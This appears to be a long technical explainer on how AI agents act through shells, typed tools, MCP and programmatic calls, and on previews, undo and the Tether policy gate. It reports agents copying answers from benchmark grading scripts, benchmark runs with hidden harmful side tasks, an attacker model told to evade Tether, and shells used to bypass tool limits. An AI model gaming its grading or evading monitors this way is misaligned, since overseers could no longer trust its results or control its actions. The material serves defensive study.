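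System calls don't show exactly how data moves inside a program. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether treats `b.txt` as containing information from `a.txt`, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This avoids missing a leak but causes some false alarms.

Network requests are harder to postpone than file changes because a program often needs the reply before it can continue, so Tether must decide whether to permit each request while the command is still running. If a command sends a permitted request and then tries to change a protected file, Tether can discard the file change but cannot undo the request.

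### How well Tether worked

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on the same recorded runs as Claude Code's Auto Mode, which come from the benchmarks MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the harmful runs, the agent had a hidden second task in addition to its ordinary one. The main results cover runs in which every action took place in the foreground and was of a kind Tether can interpret:

| Benchmark | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs blocked |
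|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Total | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 changed protected files although the task had not asked for it, for example while installing a package. Another seven contacted machines that the task had not named. Sistla and colleagues regard these 57 refusals as correct under their policy. In the remaining 17, or 1.1% of all harmless runs, the agent opened sensitive files, sometimes just by searching a whole directory tree for a word. Tether can detect that a program opened a file but not whether the agent used its contents.

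The perfect score on the 344 harmful runs is less general than it might seem, because the 199 from MonitoringBenchHonest are variations on only four harmful tasks. The team also repeatedly tested the policy on runs from the benchmarks and revised its rules, so both columns partly reflect a policy fitted to those benchmarks. However, they did not write separate rules for each harmful task, and they set each run's permissions from its ordinary task alone.

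In a separate test, the team instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to get around Tether. The attacker's success rate across ten tasks fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the team found and fixed gaps in the tracing. The team also wrote computer-checked proofs that the policy always upholds seven rules, including one that secret data never reaches the agent. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls correctly, so a gap in the tracing could still let an attack through.

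Many runs fell outside this scope. Some required judging the content of an edit, because a malicious edit to a permitted file can produce the same system calls as a helpful one. Others used background processes, which can outlive Tether's tracing, or databases, where Tether can detect a connection but cannot trace what a query does.

The team examined the remaining runs that they could replay faithfully:

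| Benchmark | Needed a judgment about content | Used background processes or databases that Tether could block |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 28.2% | 36.3% |
| LinuxArena | 22.1% | 71.5% |

The last column assumes a stricter policy that either forbids background processes and database access or requires the user's approval for them. This policy would also interrupt any harmless task that needs either one, so it is impractical for an agent that maintains a database-backed application.

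Encrypted web traffic is another practical obstacle. Tether currently decrypts it only for the simulated services in the tests. On a real network, Tether could identify the destination of most requests but would need more software to read their contents.

### Changes while the user decides

A dry run describes the system at one moment, but the system can change before the action runs. In the log job, more files can pass the age limit, another program can write to an old log, or someone can redirect a path. The saved plan limits the damage by fixing the list of files and checking each file again.

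Speculative execution doesn't repeat the command after approval, so `find` cannot select a different set of files. But the real file system can change while the result awaits approval. In the final step, as Lamprou and colleagues describe it, `try` deletes whatever now exists at each path the command deleted. If the application has created a new `october.log` in the meantime, `try` would delete it. If the command edited a file, `try` replaces the original with its own copy, which would erase any lines that another program had added in the meantime.

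Tether is less exposed to this problem because its policy decides without waiting for a person. A tool that waits for a person could store each file's modification time and refuse to overwrite any file that has changed, as the log-deletion plan does.

### Actions that reach other services

If the cleanup also emails a report to the operations team, a copy of the local file system can't show what happens after the email is sent. The agent can preview the message and its recipient, but it can preview the effects on another service only if that service offers a dry run, as Kubernetes does.

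Cutting off the network makes a command safe to run on a copy, but may also change what it does. A script that uploads each log to an archive before deleting it would probably stop at the failed upload, so the preview would show no deletions. Allowing the upload would make the preview more accurate, but would also carry out part of the action before anyone had approved it.

A typed tool can preview its effects more cleanly if the developer separates preparing an action from carrying it out. The preview can then list the files, draft the email and show the archive's address without sending anything. A shell command mixes these steps in one program, so the harness has to intercept them as they occur.

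### Whether the approval screen shows the right target

A correct preview is of little use if the user is shown something else. In July 2026, the security firm Wiz reported that some popular AI coding assistants could ask the user to approve one target but act on another, or act before the user answered, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*.

The harness can reduce this risk by taking the displayed target from the code that will carry out the action, never from the model's description. In the two-tool version of the log job, the screen would show the stored plan, and the second tool could delete only files in that plan, even if the model had told the user something different.

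### Undo as an alternative

A preview prevents a mistake only if someone notices it before the action runs, while undo can also reverse mistakes discovered later, such as deleting a log that an investigator requests a week afterwards.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes undo for a shell in which a language model helps write the commands. It considers copy-on-write layers like those in `try`, but with these, other programs cannot see the changes until the user applies them. A user who wanted to be able to cancel for several days would have to work with two versions of the file system. *NaSh* therefore lets each command change the real files and records how to reverse it. The user can work backwards through these records, and discarding one makes its change permanent, like emptying a recycle bin. The system could discard the oldest records automatically when disk space runs low.

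The simplest way to make the log job reversible is to move old logs to a holding directory and delete them a week later. But people usually delete logs to free disk space, and logs moved within the same disk still take up space until they are deleted. An operator whose disk is nearly full may not be able to wait a week.

Restoring a file also doesn't reverse what happened while it was missing. If a nightly report ran without the October log, its figures stay wrong after the log is restored. And undo cannot recall a sent email or make a leaked password secret again, so actions with such effects must be checked before they run.

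Preview and undo work well together. A preview can show that the directory is wrong before the application loses its logs, and files that looked unimportant in the list can be recovered from the holding directory. An unattended agent may have to rely mainly on undo and a policy gate, because nobody is there to read the preview.

### Do people judge previews well?

The evidence from `try` is encouraging but informal. Lamprou and colleagues report that users often rejected changes when a command had written outside the expected directory or affected more files than expected. In one example, a command made every file in a directory executable. Several users caught mistyped commands for installing software. Students who ran whole agent sessions under `try` also found it useful for catching mistaken file changes that an agent made after reading misleading information on the web.

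These reports came from colleagues and students, who may be more careful than the average user. They don't show how often people approved a harmful change, or whether the same people would have caught the mistakes by reading the command. To find out, researchers could give one group the commands and another the lists of effects, include some harmful actions in both, and count the wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

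The successful rejections mostly depended on two simple cues, the location and number of the changes. A preview can put these first. For the log job, it might begin like this:

```
412 files to delete, 1.8 GB in total
All under /var/log/app
Most recent change to any of them: 31 days ago
```

Ordinary code can produce these three lines from the stored plan. A user can compare them with the request in a few seconds and open the full list if something looks wrong.

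Lamprou and colleagues also found that a long list could overwhelm users, and added an optional module that uses a language model to summarize it. That may help with a complicated software installation, where counts are not very informative. But the summary could leave out the one change that matters, and a filename could contain text meant to mislead the model. So the full list should stay available next to the summary.

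According to Model Context Protocol, people who build autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while businesses want more detailed annotations than the protocol offers.

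## What does a narrower interface cost in ability and effort?

The planned log deletion can show a user every file before it removes anything, but it can only delete logs. If the user asks which program is filling the disk, or wants the old logs compressed instead, the agent can't help until a developer writes another tool. With a shell, it could start on either request immediately.

### Shells and typed tools on office work

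Mak and colleagues measured how much this freedom matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same office tasks through five interfaces:

- typed tools
- a shell and typed tools
- a shell
- a shell and a folder where the agent could save tools it had written for later tasks
- programmatic tool calling

Their first benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company with a chat service, a file store, a code host, a project tracker and 17 simulated coworkers. One of its 174 tasks is to screen résumés against hiring requirements posted in chat. The second, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract. The table gives the mean score, which includes partial credit, and the number of tokens used per task, in thousands.

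| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9%, 945k | 45.3%, 465k | 41.1%, 397k | 39.8%, 328k |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2%, 569k | 66.3%, 508k | 47.2%, 396k | 45.5%, 257k |
| Shell | 69.4%, 264k | 67.1%, 377k | 48.5%, 215k | 44.6%, 176k |
| Shell and saved tools | 67.1%, 249k | 66.4%, 436k | 46.9%, 237k | 45.9%, 228k |
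| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9%, 406k | 45.1%, 242k | 40.1%, 337k | 37.8%, 256k |

Agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher with the shell than with typed tools on TheAgentCompany and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents, and used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. With Opus 4.8, the average TheAgentCompany task cost $0.37 through the shell and $1.20 through typed tools. Adding typed or saved tools to the shell made no detectable difference to scores.

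The shell's lead was much less consistent on APEX-Agents than on TheAgentCompany. Counting each task once per model, the shell scored higher than typed tools in 220 cases on APEX-Agents and lower in 144, with 596 ties. On TheAgentCompany it scored higher in 161 cases and lower in 15. The gap was widest in software engineering and narrowest in corporate law. Whichever interface the agent used, most failures on APEX-Agents involved missed requirements, misapplied professional rules or wrong figures, and a shell doesn't help much with those.

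### Why the shell scored higher

One shell call can perform several steps. On TheAgentCompany, the median shell call contained four commands. With typed tools, each result normally goes back to the model, which has to process it again with every later request. Combining steps therefore explains the shell's token savings well, but it explains less of the difference in scores. Programmatic tool calling also lets a model combine steps, yet on TheAgentCompany it scored only 3.5 points higher than direct typed calls, while the shell scored 24.6 points higher. On APEX-Agents, programmatic tool calling made no detectable difference. These figures may understate the value of combining steps, because the models' programs often failed. On TheAgentCompany, 65% of program runs reported success, compared with 93% of direct typed calls.

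Familiarity is another likely cause, since models' training data includes decades of shell scripts, manuals and forum answers. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, tested whether command-line syntax helps by itself. They generated a command-line version and an MCP version of the same actions from one specification, then ran both through the same code. They tested six models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The command-line version scored higher in 10 of the 18 pairings of model and task type, and the MCP version in the other 8. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with MCP on the chores, but scored 4.9 points higher with MCP on shopping.

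Command syntax therefore has no general advantage. But the commands in this test belonged to the simulated environments, so the models could not use what they knew about real programs such as `git`. Any benefit of familiarity probably comes from that knowledge.

Missing tools can matter more than either cause. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms. On ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11.5% of tasks with 83 typed tools and 73.6% with a terminal. In one task, the agent with typed tools found the iPad it had to order but had no tool for placing the order, so it filed a support ticket instead.

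On ERPNext, a business management platform, the same model completed 55.6% of tasks with only seven typed tools, compared with 67.6% through the terminal. Those seven tools could create, read, update and delete any type of record, so they covered far more of the work. Ma and colleagues also found no clear pattern in success rates when they packaged the same functions into sets of between 30 and 511 tools. The tools' capabilities therefore matter more than their number. But a tool that can update any record also gives a misled model more ways to misuse it, and an administrator needs more rules to control it.

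### What the comparison leaves open

TheAgentCompany comes without typed tools, so Mak and colleagues built 60. These cover the operations relevant to the tasks but not everything the shell could reach, and agents might have scored higher or lower with another team's tools. APEX-Agents supplied its own 20 typed tools, and the shell's lead there was less than a third of its lead on TheAgentCompany. The tasks also differed, so the smaller lead may not be due to who built the tools.

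The APEX-Agents shell had limits on files, environment variables and execution, so its results apply to a restricted shell. Agents with full shell access might have done better or worse.

Both models now have successors. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 among the models that support the feature, but nobody has repeated the comparison with them. Better models might use typed tools more skilfully, but they still couldn't place an order without a tool for it.

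These tests included no planted text meant to mislead the agents. During development, some agents with a shell copied answers from the benchmark's grading scripts, which were in a public repository, or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of contacting them. Mak and colleagues blocked access to the repository and encrypted the coworker information before the reported runs. They recommend the shell where an operator can isolate it, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue of tools.

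### Programs that can call only typed tools

Suppose a user wants old logs removed from three applications, but only where at least 100 have built up. With programmatic tool calling, the model could write this:

```python
for app in ["web", "search", "email"]:
    directory = f"/var/log/{app}"
    preview = delete_old_logs(directory, 30, dry_run=True)
    count = len(preview["would_delete"])
    if count >= 100:
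        delete_old_logs(directory, 30, dry_run=False)
    print(app, count)
```

Here the model writes one program and reads three short lines of output. With direct calls, it would request three previews, read every path they returned, and then request the deletions.

Anthropic runs such programs in a sandboxed container. When a program reaches a tool call, it pauses while the developer's application performs the call and returns the result to the program, not into the model's context. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar system in which the model writes JavaScript and the developer's application still runs its own tools.

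Whether programmatic calling saves money depends on the task. In Anthropic's own tests, it reduced billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On customer-service tasks that needed only one or two calls at a time, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with direct tool calls on 309 function-calling tasks. Programs matched or beat direct calls for 11 of 14 models, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 72.2% to 82.8%. Three other GPT models lost about 20 to 27 points because they wrote the characters `\n` where their programs needed real line breaks. Programs also worked better for large batches of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 started to omit direct calls when a task needed slightly more than 70 at once, but its programs included all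 100 in the largest test. The functions only recorded their arguments, so the study tested whether models wrote the right calls, not how well their programs handled real results.

Ma and colleagues also found that whether code or structured calls work better depends on the model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate was 7.7 points higher when it wrote code, while Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls.

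### Gates, logs and previews for a whole program

In Anthropic's system, the application receives each call in the program separately, with its final values. In the first call, the policy gate receives `/var/log/web` instead of `f"/var/log/{app}"`. The gate can apply the same directory and age rules as it does to a direct call, and the harness can log each call separately. A field named `caller` identifies the program run that made the call. The harness should also save the program, because the separate log entries don't show that the deletions depended on finding at least 100 files.

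Some of the other protections need extra work. Anthropic's strict schema mode does not support programmatic calls, so the application has to validate the arguments itself. Approval is also harder, because this program tries to delete files immediately after counting them. The gate could hold each deletion until the user responds, but in Anthropic's system a call fails if it gets no result within about four minutes, and the model typically tries again.

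A preview of the whole program is harder still, because later calls depend on earlier results. For this program, the harness could turn every deletion into a dry run and collect the lists, because deleting one application's logs doesn't affect the others. The same method would fail for a program that deletes logs until the disk has enough free space. A dry run frees no space, so the program would go through every directory and the preview would list too many files.

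The two-tool version of the log job solves this more cleanly, because a program can call `plan_log_deletion` for many directories and the model can then call `apply_log_deletion` directly once the user has approved the plans. Anthropic's `allowed_callers` setting indicates whether the model should call a tool from programs, directly or both. The documentation describes this setting as guidance, so the application should also check `caller` and refuse any `apply_log_deletion` call that comes from a program.

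### The work of building and maintaining tools

The shell version of the log job needed no new code. The typed version now has an age check, a path check, a file limit, a list of results and a stored plan, all of which someone had to write and test.

A narrower interface also takes more work to change. If the application starts compressing its old logs, their names might end in `.log.gz`. A model with a shell can change the filename pattern on its own. A template needs a developer to edit the command and retest it. A typed tool may need changes to its code, description and policy rules, followed by another review.

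Anthropic's *advanced tool use* points out that even a correct schema cannot express when to include an optional field, which combinations make sense or what conventions a service expects. Developers therefore have to write examples as well.

Tool descriptions also take up space in the model's context. Wang cites an estimate from Anthropic's documentation that a typical setup with several servers uses about 55,000 tokens on descriptions before any work starts. A harness can reduce this by loading descriptions only when the model needs them.

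Agents can write their own tools, but this didn't help in Mak and colleagues' tests. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 created 21 tools and reused 12 of them in later tasks, but its scores didn't detectably improve. The tools were scripts that ran through the shell, so they placed no new limits on the agent.

Shell access has drawbacks too. Gradient Flow's *Your CLI Was Built for Humans, Not Agents* argues that people can guess their way past a vague error message or an incomplete manual, while an agent uses tokens on repeated attempts. It recommends CLIARE, an open-source program that tests whether commands finish without hanging, report errors clearly and produce output that software can read.

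None of these studies recorded how many hours developers spent on either approach. A typed tool is easier to justify for a task that runs every night than for one that may never come up again.

### Safe retries and outcome checks

A schema also doesn't specify what an agent should do when a call's result never arrives. Suppose a tool emails the cleanup report to the operations team and the connection fails. As in Wang's timeout case, the agent can't tell whether the action took place. The team may get two reports if the agent tries again, or none if it doesn't. A more capable model can't solve this because it doesn't receive the missing information either.

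The developer can prevent duplicate emails by giving each email a request number and reusing that number for every attempt. If the mail service records the numbers it has processed, it can ignore repeats, so the agent can retry safely without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. A separate tool that looks up the request number would also let the agent confirm that the message went out.

In Wang's tests, tools designed to control repeated or outdated changes reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0. Allowing interrupted calls to resume raised recovery by 100 points, as did saving a call's progress outside the running process. Wang created failures to match each feature, so these figures show that the features work but not how often real agents need them. The value of checking the outcome varied considerably between models.

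The log plan is already fairly safe to repeat, because a deleted file cannot be deleted again. A `check_log_deletion` tool could take the plan number and list any planned files that still exist. A command-line program could offer the same features, but somebody would still have to build them.

When the model chooses a valid action but writes the call incorrectly, the harness can also keep the action and request only a corrected call. In Shi, Pang and Li's tests with Gemini-2.5-Flash, a method based on this idea raised scores in all six settings, by 0.8 to 9.0 points.

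### A shell alongside typed tools

Current products mix these interfaces. OpenAI lets developers combine built-in tools, their own functions, programmatic calling and remote MCP servers. Anthropic lets developers make some tools callable from programs and restrict others to direct calls, although programs cannot call tools from its MCP connector. In a test reported in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code gave the model descriptions of 27 built-in tools, three tools for reading MCP resources and 44 tools from GitHub's MCP server.

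An agent with an unrestricted shell can bypass both the limits built into its typed tools and the policy rules written for them. For example, the 30-day minimum in `delete_old_logs` applies only when the model calls that tool.

Agents often use the shell instead of the tools provided, even when no attacker is involved. Alier Forment and colleagues ran an agent 21 times with a working GitHub MCP server. It used only the server's tools in six runs and only the shell in another six. Telling the agent which interface to use made little difference. The team then gave the MCP server its own credentials and gave the shell none, so attempts to use GitHub's command-line program failed.

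The same arrangement would work for the logs. An operator can run `delete_old_logs` as a separate service, under an account allowed to delete log files, and put the shell in a sandbox that can read `/var/log` but not change it. The agent can then use the shell to find which program is filling the disk, but must use the typed tool to delete any logs.

### The 2026 debate over command lines and MCP

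Developers have debated much of this as a choice between command-line interfaces (CLIs) and MCP. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares the two on 14 points and favours CLIs for setup, speed and cost, and MCP for security, governance and scale.

Supporters of the command line say models already know programs such as `git`, can combine them freely, and can read a program's help text only when they need it. MCP's supporters reply that most people use agents in a browser or on a phone, without a shell, and that many business services have no command-line program. Gradient Flow adds that MCP provides a standard way to sign in, with permissions for each user and a record for auditors. It recommends command lines for local work on code, files and data, and MCP for hosted services with many users.

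The argument that MCP uses more tokens than the command line has the weakest support. Practitioners' estimates range from about 3 to 35 times as many. Alier Forment and colleagues tested this with one GitHub task, seven harnesses and five models. In 13 direct comparisons, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The harness made a more consistent difference, and the one that used the most tokens used 20 times as many as the one that used the fewest. In repeated runs, agents completed the task 25 times out of 29 with each interface.

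How a harness delivers tool descriptions may explain part of the spread. Four harnesses sent all 44 GitHub descriptions with every request, and their completed MCP runs used a median of 216,986 input tokens. A fifth, Hermes, fetched descriptions on demand and used 70,836. Hermes differed in other ways too, so the delivery method may not account for the whole gap.

The argument about security is partly about defaults. A general shell lets an agent run any program its account permits, while an MCP server offers only the operations its developer has declared. But an MCP server can also offer a shell, and Baig and colleagues' test showed that a command line limited to fixed operations can be as restrictive as a typed tool.
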